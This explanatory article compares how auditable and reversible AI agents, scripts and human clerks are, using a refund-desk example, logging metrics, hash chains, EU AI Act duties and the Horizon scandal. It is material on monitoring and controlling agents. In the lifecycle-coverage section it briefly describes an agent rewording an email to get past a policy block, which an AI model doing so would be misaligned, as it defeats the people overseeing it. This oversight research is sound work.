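# Auditability and reversibility of automated systems compared with human workflows

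## What is being compared, and what the two properties mean

Auditability and reversibility are properties of the way an organisation gets a task done. A task is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to establish later what happened, whether the rules allowed it and who was responsible. It is reversible to the extent that someone can undo its effects. Offices use signed forms, ledgers, second approvals and correction slips for these purposes, while computer systems use automatic logs, access permissions, backups and undo commands.

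A common argument for automation is that software is easier to audit and reverse than human work. A program can record each step as it runs, process the same case again, work within fixed permissions and keep the earlier version of whatever it changes. Office work done by people usually offers less of each. If the argument is right, mistakes in automated work are easier to find and correct, so automating a task could reduce harm even if the software errs as often as the person did.

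Financial auditors have long held a narrower version of this view about controls, which are steps that prevent or catch an error, such as matching an invoice to an order. The 2010 text of the international auditing standard ISA 315, published by Chartered Accountants Ireland, says that manual controls may be less reliable than automated ones because people can more easily bypass, ignore or override them and also make simple mistakes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, applies this view in *AS 2201*. An auditor who has tested a fully automated control once may rely on that test in later years without repeating it.

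The permission applies only if the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations work, the auditor keeps testing them, and the auditor verifies that the automated control itself is unchanged. Even an unchanged program can go wrong if the data it uses change. An interest calculation depends on its rate table, and a control that assumes a file holds only positive amounts stops working once someone posts a credit. The ISA 315 text also describes people as better suited to large, unusual or non-recurring transactions, and to errors that are hard to define in advance. So the professional version of the claim covers fixed rules, in stable conditions, with people protecting the program. It is also mostly about consistency, which is only part of the general argument.

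The practice of testing an automated control once and relying on the result for a whole year does not transfer easily to AI. *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)*, from the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants (ISCA), leaves the auditor's responsibilities over IT systems unchanged when a company adopts robotics or artificial intelligence, which is reasonable as a statement of duty. But one test is enough for the year only because the program applies the same rule to the same input every time, and an AI model may handle the same case differently on two occasions with no change to its program.

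### Auditability, accountability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing, auditability and accountability. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for that process to succeed. Accountability is the goal, a state in which an auditor can establish a violation and identify who was responsible.

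Nian and colleagues give the example of a company's AI system that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company now needs to know what happened, whether it broke policy, and who or what was responsible. They argue that no such system can be accountable without being auditable, and divide auditability into five dimensions: the action, its context, its compliance, the chain of responsibility and the integrity of the record.

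Full accountability depends on auditability, but it also requires someone to answer for what went wrong. An audit of a barely auditable system produces no verdict, and an organisation can hold an excellent record of a violation and do nothing about it. An employer can question, retrain or dismiss a clerk, but nobody can usefully discipline a program, and better logging does not change that. Responsibility for automated work therefore has to fall on whoever wrote, configured, authorised or deployed the program, and the evidence has to trace back to them.

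Observability, an engineering term for the ability to watch a running system through traces and dashboards, overlaps with auditability but does not guarantee it. A dashboard may show every prompt and the name of every tool but not who approved an action, which is often what an auditor needs to know.

### Restoration and compensation

In research on automated planning, an action is reversible if later actions can undo its effects. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines an action as reversible within a budget *k* if later actions can undo its outcomes at a relevant cost of at most *k*. The budget matters because undoing a mistake is of little use if it costs more than the mistake itself. Both definitions leave open what counts as undoing, and there are two quite different answers.

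Restoration puts the earlier state back. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for doing so exactly. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outside party must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first requirement, so even a well-documented mistake sometimes can't be fully undone.

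Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The idea comes from database research. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes it as undoing effects "in a semantic manner" rather than physically restoring a prior state. In the paper's example, a customer returns goods after the sale may have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether it gives a full refund or store credit, and whether it cancels the order and removes the name. Compensation guarantees a consistent state, but that state may differ from the one the shop would have been in had the sale never happened.

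Some actions allow neither restoration nor compensation, and disclosing a secret is the clearest example. Others can be compensated but not restored. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several AI agents working on shared systems, classes external email and payments as operations that "admit no reverse at any cost". That is correct for restoration, since no command can erase a completed payment, but a mistaken payment can still be compensated if the recipient sends the money back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences as well as by the command, because reverting a file on one machine does not retract a release that has already gone out.

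The two properties can also conflict. Correcting a mistake without leaving a trace destroys the evidence an auditor would want. Bookkeepers solved this with the reversing entry, which cancels an earlier entry but leaves it legible. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, does the same. It adds each compensation to the history as a new step and leaves the original records in place.

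### One task done three ways

A customer writes to a support desk to say that she has moved house, that her parcel went to her old address, and that she would like her money back. The desk has to correct her address in the customer database, refund her $40 and email her a confirmation.

In a human workflow, people carry out the task by following a procedure. A clerk reads the message, types in the new address, issues the refund in the payment system and writes the email. By default this leaves a payment entry, a sent message and a changed record. If the database keeps a history, it also stores the old address, the clerk's login and the time. Her reasons for settling on $40, and whether she checked that the message came from the customer, go unrecorded unless the procedure requires her to write a note. Organisations fill part of this gap with approvals, reviews and reconciliations, which PCAOB's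 *Auditing Standard No. 12* lists as controls for manual systems. The same standard directs auditors who plan to rely on such controls to test whether staff apply them consistently.

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer fixed in advance. Here the customer fills in a form, and a script checks the order number, applies the refund rule, updates the same database, calls the same payment system and sends a standard email. Those systems keep the same traces as before. The script can also produce an execution log, an automatic record of what the program did, when, and with what inputs and results, though it holds only what the programmer chose to include. Anyone who has the version of the code that ran can read the rule that produced $40, which is a kind of evidence the clerk cannot offer. The weaknesses also differ from those of the clerk's workflow. The risks in *Auditing Standard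 No. 12* include programs that process data inaccurately, unauthorised changes to programs and inappropriate manual intervention. A wrong refund rule repeats the same error for every customer it covers, though this also makes the error easier to reconstruct.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. Here it receives the customer's message in her own words, an instruction to resolve the complaint, and access to tools for looking up orders, editing records, issuing refunds and sending mail. The model chooses which requests to make to these tools, known as tool calls, and in what order, so it might look through three old orders before arriving at $40, or it might go straight to the refund. Agent software commonly keeps some trace of these calls, but Nian and colleagues find that the usual traces often omit the details needed to reconstruct an action,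 as well as retries, approvals and handovers between agents, and are seldom protected against undetected alteration. No line of code contains the rule for $40, either. The agent can write an explanation, but that is another output of the model, and its accuracy needs separate evidence.

The clerk, the script and the agent differ a good deal in the evidence they leave about why they acted, but much less in what anyone can undo. The old address can be restored if the database kept it, someone at the desk has permission to write it back, and no parcel has left for the wrong house. Correcting a mistaken refund means making a new charge, perhaps with the customer's consent, which compensates for the refund rather than undoing it. Once the customer has read the email, no one can undo that. These limits come from the database, the payment system and the customer's inbox, and are the same whoever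 or whatever made the change. Anyone arguing that automated work is more reversible therefore has to identify something that automation adds, such as a saved copy that the script takes before each edit and the clerk does not.

Most real support desks use more than one kind of worker. For example, an AI agent might read the message and propose a refund, a script compare the amount with a limit, and a clerk approve anything above it. Calling the whole process "auditable" or "reversible" conveys little because its parts differ. The limit check is repeatable, the agent's reading of the message may not be, and the clerk's approval is recorded as a click, with no evidence of whether she looked at the case. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) proposes a shared workflow record for such arrangements. It would describe the agent's tasks and authority, where people review or override it, how the process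 recovers from failure, and the total effort the work takes, including checking and repair. With such a record, an organisation can ask which property holds for which part and closely examine the points where work passes from one kind of worker to another.

### Available, used and effective

The statement "the system has logs and an undo function" could mean that these features are available (the product offers them), in use (someone has switched them on and configured them properly) or effective (they prevent or limit harm). For example, a customer database may be able to keep old addresses, but an administrator has turned the history off to save storage. Or the history may be on, but nobody checks it until the parcel has gone.

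Auditors work with a similar distinction. The PCAOB separates a deficiency in design, where a necessary control is missing or would not achieve its purpose even if it ran as designed, from a deficiency in operation, where a well-designed control does not run as designed or the person performing it lacks the authority or competence. An auditor may not infer that a control is effective from the absence of misstatements, and has to test the control directly. By the same reasoning, a support desk cannot conclude that its safeguards work just because no one has complained about wrong refunds.

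Undo is far from automatic in AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it coded expose any rollback mechanism, a way to return to an earlier recorded state. The count covers research papers and systems, so it is a poor guide to what a company can buy. *CoAgent* explains why undo often cannot be added afterwards. Deleting a database, for example, destroys the information needed to restore it, so the tool's builder has to arrange for a copy before the deletion runs.

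The gap between use and effect is harder to see because the records look correct. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) opens with a spacecraft control scenario in which a user selects Reject and the workflow submits the command anyway. The interface records the rejection correctly, so an auditor who read only the approval log would conclude that the safeguard had worked. To find where this happens, the study ran 3,300 approval episodes and replayed public workflows from n8n, a tool for building automations. It paired approvals with rejections on the same starting state and checked the resulting state of the systems directly.

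Evidence about harm is even scarcer. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery on files, databases and browsers, and replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs against their approval policy. They say this work does not show reduced harm in real deployments.

Human safeguards go through the same stages. A rule that two people must sign each large refund can exist in the manual, be followed every day, and still achieve nothing if the second person signs without reading. This makes it easy to bias the comparison by accident, for example by comparing the log an agent could keep with the notes a busy clerk actually keeps, or a conscientious clerk with an agent on its default settings.

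## Execution logs: what a record must contain

The software around an AI model, not the model itself, writes the execution log, so the log's contents depend on where a programmer put the recording code and which details that code keeps. Two support desks could use the same model to process identical refunds and end up with very different evidence.

### From tool call to stored record

To issue the refund, the model writes a short structured request that names the refund tool and gives the order number, 5512, and the amount, $40. The model has no direct connection to the payment system, so it can only make the request. The agent software reads it, checks that the tool exists and that the details have the right form, and may compare the request with the agent's permissions or hold it until a person approves. In a careful design, the software writes a first log entry at this stage, so that a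 crash halfway through still leaves evidence of the attempt. The software then calls the payment system, receives a reference number or an error message, and writes a second entry with the result. Both entries go into a file or database under a shared run number, so that someone can later put the steps back in order.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) recommends recording before an action, after it and whenever it fails. The record should include the tool's parameters, the request that triggered the action and the agent's chain of reasoning. In the paper's sample code, however, the entry before an action holds the time, session, function name and phase, but no parameters. For the refund, such an entry would show that the refund function was about to run, but not the amount or the recipient. The code is only a sketch, but it is easy to end up with similar entries, because the function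 name is available automatically, while somebody has to decide which parameters to keep.

The table compares a thin entry of this kind with an adequate one. In this example, the desk requires a clerk's approval for any refund above $25.

| Field | Inadequate entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 | 14:02:11, completed 14:02:12 |
| Action | Refund tool called | Refund tool called |
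| Details | None | Order 5512, $40, to the card used for the purchase |
| Result | None | Succeeded, with the payment system's reference number |
| Trigger | None | The customer's message, by its ticket number |
| Approval | None | Clerk's login, amount shown to her, time of approval |
| Actor | None | Agent, model version, and the employee or team that deployed it |
| Place in the run | None | Run 7031, fourth step, first attempt |

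The time, action, details and result are enough to reconstruct what happened to the money. An auditor needs the other rows to decide whether the desk's rules allowed the refund and who is responsible for it. The payment reference is important because it lets the auditor match the entry with the payment system's own books.

A conventional script needs a smaller record, because the version number of its code is enough to find the refund rule. An agent has no such rule to look up, so its log also has to keep the instructions and whatever the model had read before it acted, which can be a lot of material. An essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a set of training exercises for people who handle legal evidence, describes an agent that retrieves 400 passages, discards 380 of them, calls three tools and retries one, and ordinary logs keep almost none of this.

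The recording code also has to be in the right place. Yu examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 35 tools and about 135,000 lines of code, and found no structured audit trail for tool actions. The framework had a component for reporting events in a fixed format, but 68 of its 200 source files bypassed it and wrote ordinary log messages directly. Some events are therefore recorded in a structured form and others as free text, which makes automatic checking difficult. Over four versions, the code grew from 91 files to 200, while the share of files with their own logging code fell only from 37% to 34%, so developers evidently wrote new parts of the program in the same way as the old ones. Yu studied only one framework and identified logging code by searching the source for typical commands, so the figures describe how the code is organised, not how many actions went unrecorded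 in use.

The alternative is to require every tool call to pass through one checkpoint. Nian and colleagues tested such a checkpoint, their own program Aegis, which stores the tool's name, its full parameters, its output, the time and the policy decision. In their tests, the median delay over 1,000 consecutive calls was 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that a model typically takes to respond, so speed is a poor reason for keeping thin entries. Privacy is a better reason, because a full entry for the change of address contains the customer's old and new addresses. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with the data-minimisation rules of laws such as the EU's GDPR. They suggest redaction or restricted access but do not establish that either would leave enough evidence for an audit.

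A checkpoint can also miss what happens inside a single call. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI assistant, and found an add-on whose instructions included downloading a script from the internet and running it immediately. A log of tool calls would record only that command, even if the script then changed a hundred files.

### The five dimensions and their metrics

Nian and colleagues distinguish five dimensions: action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. Each corresponds to one part of the verdict an auditor must reach. Their metrics are easiest to follow with the support desk example.

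Suppose the task has five steps that matter under the desk's rules. The agent looks up the order, a clerk approves the refund, and the agent then changes the address, issues the refund and sends the email. The clerk approved the refund in a chat window, so the log has no entry for that step. For the address change, the log records the tool's name, the time, the details and the result. For the other three steps, it records only the tool's name and the time.

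Action recoverability has two metrics. The action coverage rate is the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

action coverage = recorded relevant actions ÷ all relevant actions = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

Record fidelity measures how much the entries contain. For each recorded action, the auditor takes the fields needed to reconstruct its outward effect and works out what fraction of them the log holds. Fidelity is the average of these fractions. With four necessary fields per action (name, time, details and result), the lookup, the refund and the email each score 2/4 and the change of address scores 4/4:

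record fidelity = (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.625

Coverage and fidelity have to be read together, because fidelity is an average over recorded actions only and can improve when the log gets worse. If the desk stopped logging the email, coverage would fall to 0.6 but fidelity would rise to about 0.67. Both metrics also give every action the same weight, so coverage is still 0.8 even though the log omits the approval, the one step that determines whether the refund was legitimate.

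Lifecycle coverage partly makes up for this by counting phases of the work. In the example, the log captures two of the three phases (gathering information, approval and execution), so coverage is 2/3. A companion metric called gap burden adds up the length of whatever is missing, here one step. Phases matter because the same final action can have very different histories. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the text and obtains approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the email that went out, an auditor cannot distinguish an ordinary message from one that the agent reworded to get past a block. Lifecycle coverage also cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that happened without leaving a record, unless the software marks the start and end of each phase.

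The metric for responsibility attribution is the fraction of actions whose record includes the whole chain, from the program that carried out the action back to the person or organisation that initiated it. The thin log scores zero because it names nobody. Naming the agent would not raise the score, because the rest of the chain would still be missing. The chain also breaks wherever several people or programs share one account. Even Aegis, with its full entries, records the immediate actor and the session but not the whole chain of delegation behind them.

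The scale for evidence integrity runs from a log that anyone can alter unnoticed to one with digital signatures. The other four dimensions depend on evidence integrity, because a complete record is of little use if someone could have rewritten it.

On this definition, an execution is auditable if it meets a threshold on each of seven metrics, including coverage, fidelity and integrity. Each organisation sets its own thresholds, and Nian and colleagues offer no evidence on where they should lie. A desk that requires 75% action coverage would meet that threshold even with the approval missing from the log. The scores are most useful for comparing two versions of the same log or finding its weakest part, and much less useful for certifying that an execution is auditable.

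### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

An auditor who checks a rule against a log may find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Policy checkability is the fraction of rules for which the auditor can tell, so it depends on which rules the auditor wants to check.

The support desk might have three rules: refunds above $25 need a clerk's approval, confirmation emails may go only to the address on the customer's account, and the refund tool may run only during office hours. The thin log is enough to check the office-hours rule, which requires only the tool's name and the time. It is not enough to check the other two because it contains no amounts, approvals or recipients, so its score is 1/3.

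Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires. If some field in *F* is missing from the records of every step that could help decide the rule, the rule is undecidable, because deciding it requires each field in *F* to appear somewhere in the combined record.

They say the result is not deep, but it means in practice that logging more events cannot make up for a missing field. If the log format has no field for the refund amount, the log can't be used to check the $25 rule, whether it records one refund or a million. It also can't be used to check a monthly limit per customer or a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid. Buying more storage or keeping the log for longer will not help, and a field added after an incident covers only later cases.

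However, whether an audit requires a particular field can depend on what else the log contains. If the log contained an approval for every refund, the desk would have followed the $25 rule whatever the amounts were, and the auditor would not need them. A field missing from the agent's log may also exist elsewhere. The payment system has its own entry for the $40, and an auditor who can match the two records can recover the amount. The proposition therefore applies to all the evidence together, and shared reference numbers are valuable because they help auditors match records. The proposition is probably most useful before deployment, when a company can list the fields that each of its rules needs and compare them with the log format.

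The essay in ComplexDiscovery's exercises lists other design choices that limit what a log can prove. Engineers may store one request in a hundred, delete entries after 30 days, or omit the version of the model that answered. Each choice can make sense for cost or debugging. If the log records an approver's name but not the time between the request and her answer, a company can prove that someone approved the request but not how long she looked at it. The essay's useful advice is to ask how someone designed a log as well as what it contains. Engineers may limit a log to save storage rather than to hide something, so the essay overstates its case when it calls an agent's log the first draft of its operator's defence. The imaginary tutor in the exercise makes the same objection.

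The rules discussed so far are structural, so a program can check them by comparing fields. A rule against the agent disclosing information that could identify a customer requires judgment. Even if the log holds the complete text of the email, somebody still has to decide whether a street name and an order date are enough to identify the customer.

### Security findings in six open-source projects

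To see how far existing agents are from these standards, Nian and colleagues used another of their programs, Agent Audit, which checks source code for known weaknesses without running it. They applied it to six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. It reported 617 security findings, including 269 rated critical and 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

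They conclude that public agent code is badly prepared for auditing, reasoning that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The link between security and logging is weaker than this suggests, because a tool can accept a dangerous command and still log it perfectly, and none of the 617 findings is about whether a log contains a particular field. A finding is also not necessarily a fault. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, it produced 680 raw findings and classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because the platform trusts its extensions by design. The proportion may be quite different for the six projects, but the OpenClaw result is a reason not to treat 617 as a count of confirmed defects.

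The sample is small, leans towards research code and includes no commercial products, which may have audit systems that outsiders cannot see. Yu's study of ZeroClaw covers only one framework but is better evidence on this point, because Yu looked for the logging code itself. Neither study checked an agent's log against what the agent had done in use. Nian and colleagues have not yet audited a single deployed system on all five dimensions.

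### Recovering information when logs are missing

Logs can go missing for ordinary reasons. Someone copies an agent's answer into a report or a ticket without the details of its origin, or three companies each hold part of the record. Nian and colleagues tested whether it is then possible to tell from the text alone which of several agents wrote which part.

Implicit execution tracing must be in place before the agents write the text. A language model writes by choosing each token, a word or part of a word, from a range of likely candidates. The method uses a secret key to tilt these choices slightly, so that each agent's text carries a faint statistical pattern. An auditor with the keys can later move a window along the text, score which agent's pattern fits best, and mark where the best fit changes.

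The tests used groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The passages it recovered scored 0.81 to 0.84 for overlap with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, agent-level accuracy was only 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for rival methods. Guessing evenly among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time if each guess were simply scored right or wrong. The rival methods scored far below that, so the measure is probably stricter, but 24% is still much too low to justify blaming a particular agent.

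The tests also covered only accidental damage, such as redaction and shuffled boundaries between speakers, and not deliberate attempts to erase the pattern. The method recovers authorship, which is a small part of what an auditor needs. At the support desk, it might show which of two agents drafted the confirmation email. It could not recover the refund amount or whether a clerk approved it, and Nian and colleagues state that no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace. For those facts, the desk would do better to consult the payment system and the clerk.

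### Human records and logs of human work

Records that people keep can also lack necessary fields. A paper refund form with no box for the amount is no better than a log that omits it. Meeting minutes usually give the decision but leave out most of the discussion. A signature is evidence that someone approved a page, but not that she read it. Support tickets are more flexible because the clerk can write whatever seems relevant, including her reasons. But she is describing her own work, usually after the event, and may write only "refunded" when she is busy.

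Unlike a record, memory doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand what it will contain. A manager can ask the clerk why she settled on $40, or whether the caller seemed to know the old address, and may get a useful answer even if no form included the question. But the clerk may have forgotten, may have confused two customers, or may have a reason to make her account sound better.

In hospitals, electronic health record software keeps an audit log of who opened which patient's record, when, and what they did there. The log is probably better evidence of the order and timing of those actions than a doctor's memory at the end of a long shift. But if a record stayed open for twelve minutes, the log can't show whether the doctor was reading it or talking to the patient with the screen still on. Only someone who was there can explain that. Logs and personal accounts can't replace each other where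 they cover different facts. If they conflict about the same fact, that is a good reason to investigate.

Hospital logs also complicate the contrast between people and machines, because people do the work and software records it. Similarly, if a support clerk issues the refund through the payment system, its log can hold her login, the order, the amount, the time and the result. That record has a fidelity of 4/4, twice the score of the agent's thin entry. A good part of the advantage attributed to automation therefore comes from using software that keeps records, and an organisation can get that part without automating the work.

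An agent does all of its work through software, so every action passes through some program that could record it. A clerk may phone the customer, ask a colleague across the desk or check a note stuck to her monitor, and none of this reaches a log unless she writes it down. An employer could close much of the gap by recording screens, keystrokes and calls, but many staff would resent that much surveillance, which is not a concern with software.

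The advantage shrinks again when people and agents share the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work of this kind. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who had which role, how work was handed over, whether anyone exercised oversight, and how misunderstandings were repaired. For example, a log could record every one of the agent's tool calls perfectly and still omit the chat-window approval that made the refund legitimate.

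### Legal and standards duties in December 2026

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which does not yet apply, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For most systems, the article does not list specific fields, so the provider has to work out which events and details to record for these purposes.

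Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the exception. Logs for these systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list omits input data that led to no match, so a log limited to the minimum would help an auditor investigate a false identification but not a failure to recognise someone the system should have identified.

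Article 19 (*Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires providers to keep logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26, in the European Commission's text, sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. A company that expects claims to surface after a year has good reason to keep its logs longer.

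The AI omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent that handles refunds for a shop would probably not count as high-risk. The pressure on such a company to keep good logs comes instead from courts and investigators, who, as ComplexDiscovery points out, can ask what an agent did without waiting for the Act.

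Technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is in preparation. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says the standard describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model, a shared scheme for what log entries contain. It adds that organisations should use the standard alongside a risk management system. The final vote on the draft opened on 28 August 2026. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, is tied more closely to the Act. Its subjects include how to choose which events to log and what a deployer needs for monitoring, according to *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* from VDE, the German electrical engineering association. It had reached the public enquiry stage in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Both standards are voluntary,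 but if the EU formally adopts the European one for the Act, following it will give a provider a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), creates no legal duty either. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report names auditability as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, and lists traceable identity and legibility as separate principles. Nian and colleagues instead treat the chain of responsibility as part of auditability, so a company that adopts the Singapore list would need to combine at least two of its principles to get what Nian and colleagues call an auditable agent. Bengio and colleagues caution that the practices and evidence behind the ten principles vary considerably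 in maturity, and that work on multi-agent systems is among the least settled.

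## Whether the record can be trusted

A log can contain every field an auditor needs and still be worthless if the person under investigation could have edited it. Less obviously, a log can be false from the start, even if nobody has changed it since the software wrote it. In Britain, false records of this kind helped send innocent people to prison. Cryptography deals well with later edits but does almost nothing about entries that were false when written.

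### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rate how well a log is protected on a scale from 0 to 3. Level 0 has no protection, so anyone with access to the database can change an entry without detection. Level 1 is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from deleting or reordering old ones. Level 2 adds a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it through a number calculated from their contents, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. At level 3 the software also signs entries with a secret key, so an outsider with the matching public key can check them without relying on the system that produced them.

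Levels 2 and 3 are tamper-evident, meaning someone who checks the log can detect later alterations. Nian and colleagues consider this protection nearly absent from existing agent systems. They base this on a survey of research papers and frameworks, only two of which offered it, so commercial products may do better.

The scale ranks techniques but leaves out who controls them. An append-only log offers little protection against an administrator who can switch the restriction off. If the signing key is on the same server as the log, whoever takes over the server can sign forgeries. A level 2 log may therefore be harder to falsify than a level 3 log with a badly guarded key.

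### A three-entry hash chain

A hash function turns any data into a number of fixed length, and always gives the same number for the same data. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, whose results are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

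| Entry | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Looked up order 5512 | 0 × 7 + 5512 = 5512 | 512 |
| 2. Refunded $40 | 512 × 7 + 40 = 3624 | 624 |
| 3. Sent email at 14:05 | 624 × 7 + 1405 = 5773 | 773 |

Suppose a support desk employee steals $360 and hides the theft by changing the second entry to a refund of $400. The stored hash is still 624, but 512 × 7 + 400 is 3984, so the hash should now be 984. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. If he replaces 624 with 984, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because 984 × 7 + 1405 is 8293, which gives 293 instead of the stored 773.

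An employee who controls the whole log can also replace 773 with 293, which makes every link consistent again. A computer could do the same for thousands of later entries almost at once, and no one could tell from the file alone that the chain had been rebuilt.

The remedy is to keep the latest hash somewhere he can't reach. If the desk sends 773 to an outside auditor at the close of business, the auditor can recalculate the chain next morning, get 293 and know that somebody has rewritten it. With that one number, the auditor can detect a change to any entry up to that point. The auditor can also tell whether someone has deleted the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. The hash doesn't cover entries added since the desk last sent one, and the auditor would need a second copy of the log to find the original amount.

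The toy function is also useless in practice because different entries can easily have the same hash. A refund of $1,040 gives 4624, and so the same hash as a refund of $40. A thief could replace one amount with the other to steal $1,000 without breaking any link. Functions such as SHA-256 make it impractical to find two entries that match in this way.

Tamper-evident records take little time to produce. Aegis, the checkpoint program that Nian and colleagues built, signs its records and links them in a hash chain, which puts it at level 3. In their tests, the whole check before a tool call took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. An agent that made 100 calls would lose about a second. Nian and colleagues say the figure covers both checking actions and writing tamper-evident records, but their list of timed steps does not mention writing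 the record, so the true total may be higher. They also tested their own program, on calls made one after another. A busy system could be slower, though even ten times the median delay would add less than a tenth of a second to each call.

### The Post Office Horizon case

A hash chain can show that an entry has not changed since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true. If a refund fails but the refund tool reports success, the software will hash and sign a false entry, which will then pass every integrity check. The Horizon scandal shows how much harm can follow when people treat a false record as fact.

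The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered their sales and cash movements, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. Some subpostmasters used their savings to cover losses they could not explain, and many faced prosecution for theft, fraud or false accounting.

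Some of these losses existed only in the software. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash to another branch. When the screen did not move on, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts then included £24,000 that did not exist. An integrity check could have confirmed that nobody had altered the four entries, even though three of them described deliveries that had not happened.

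Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In December 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, such a transaction could appear under the subpostmaster's own login, so a login did not prove who had made an entry. Fraser also found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, as Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* reports.

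#### The presumption that computers work

Until the law changed in 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence in an English criminal court to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly at the relevant times, and that any faults had not affected its output. This summary of the conditions comes from Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, in a February debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

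Parliament repealed section 69 on the recommendation of the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law. The Post Office had supported repeal in a 1995 consultation, in which its criminal law division called the old rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", as Computer Weekly reports. After the repeal, courts applied an old common-law presumption about machines. In the classic version, which Green gives in *Computer says guilty* (2023), a court presumes that mechanical instruments were in order unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), describes the same presumption for computers.

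A defendant could rebut the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence she needed. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find a fault. It cites the trial of Seema Misra, who went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, and whose judge also failed to see what was wrong.

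In the seven years before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or their staff a year, according to Computer Weekly. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, or more than 50 a year. The rise was a good reason to examine the system before prosecuting anyone else, though it doesn't prove that the defendants were innocent, since a new accounting system might also expose more theft.

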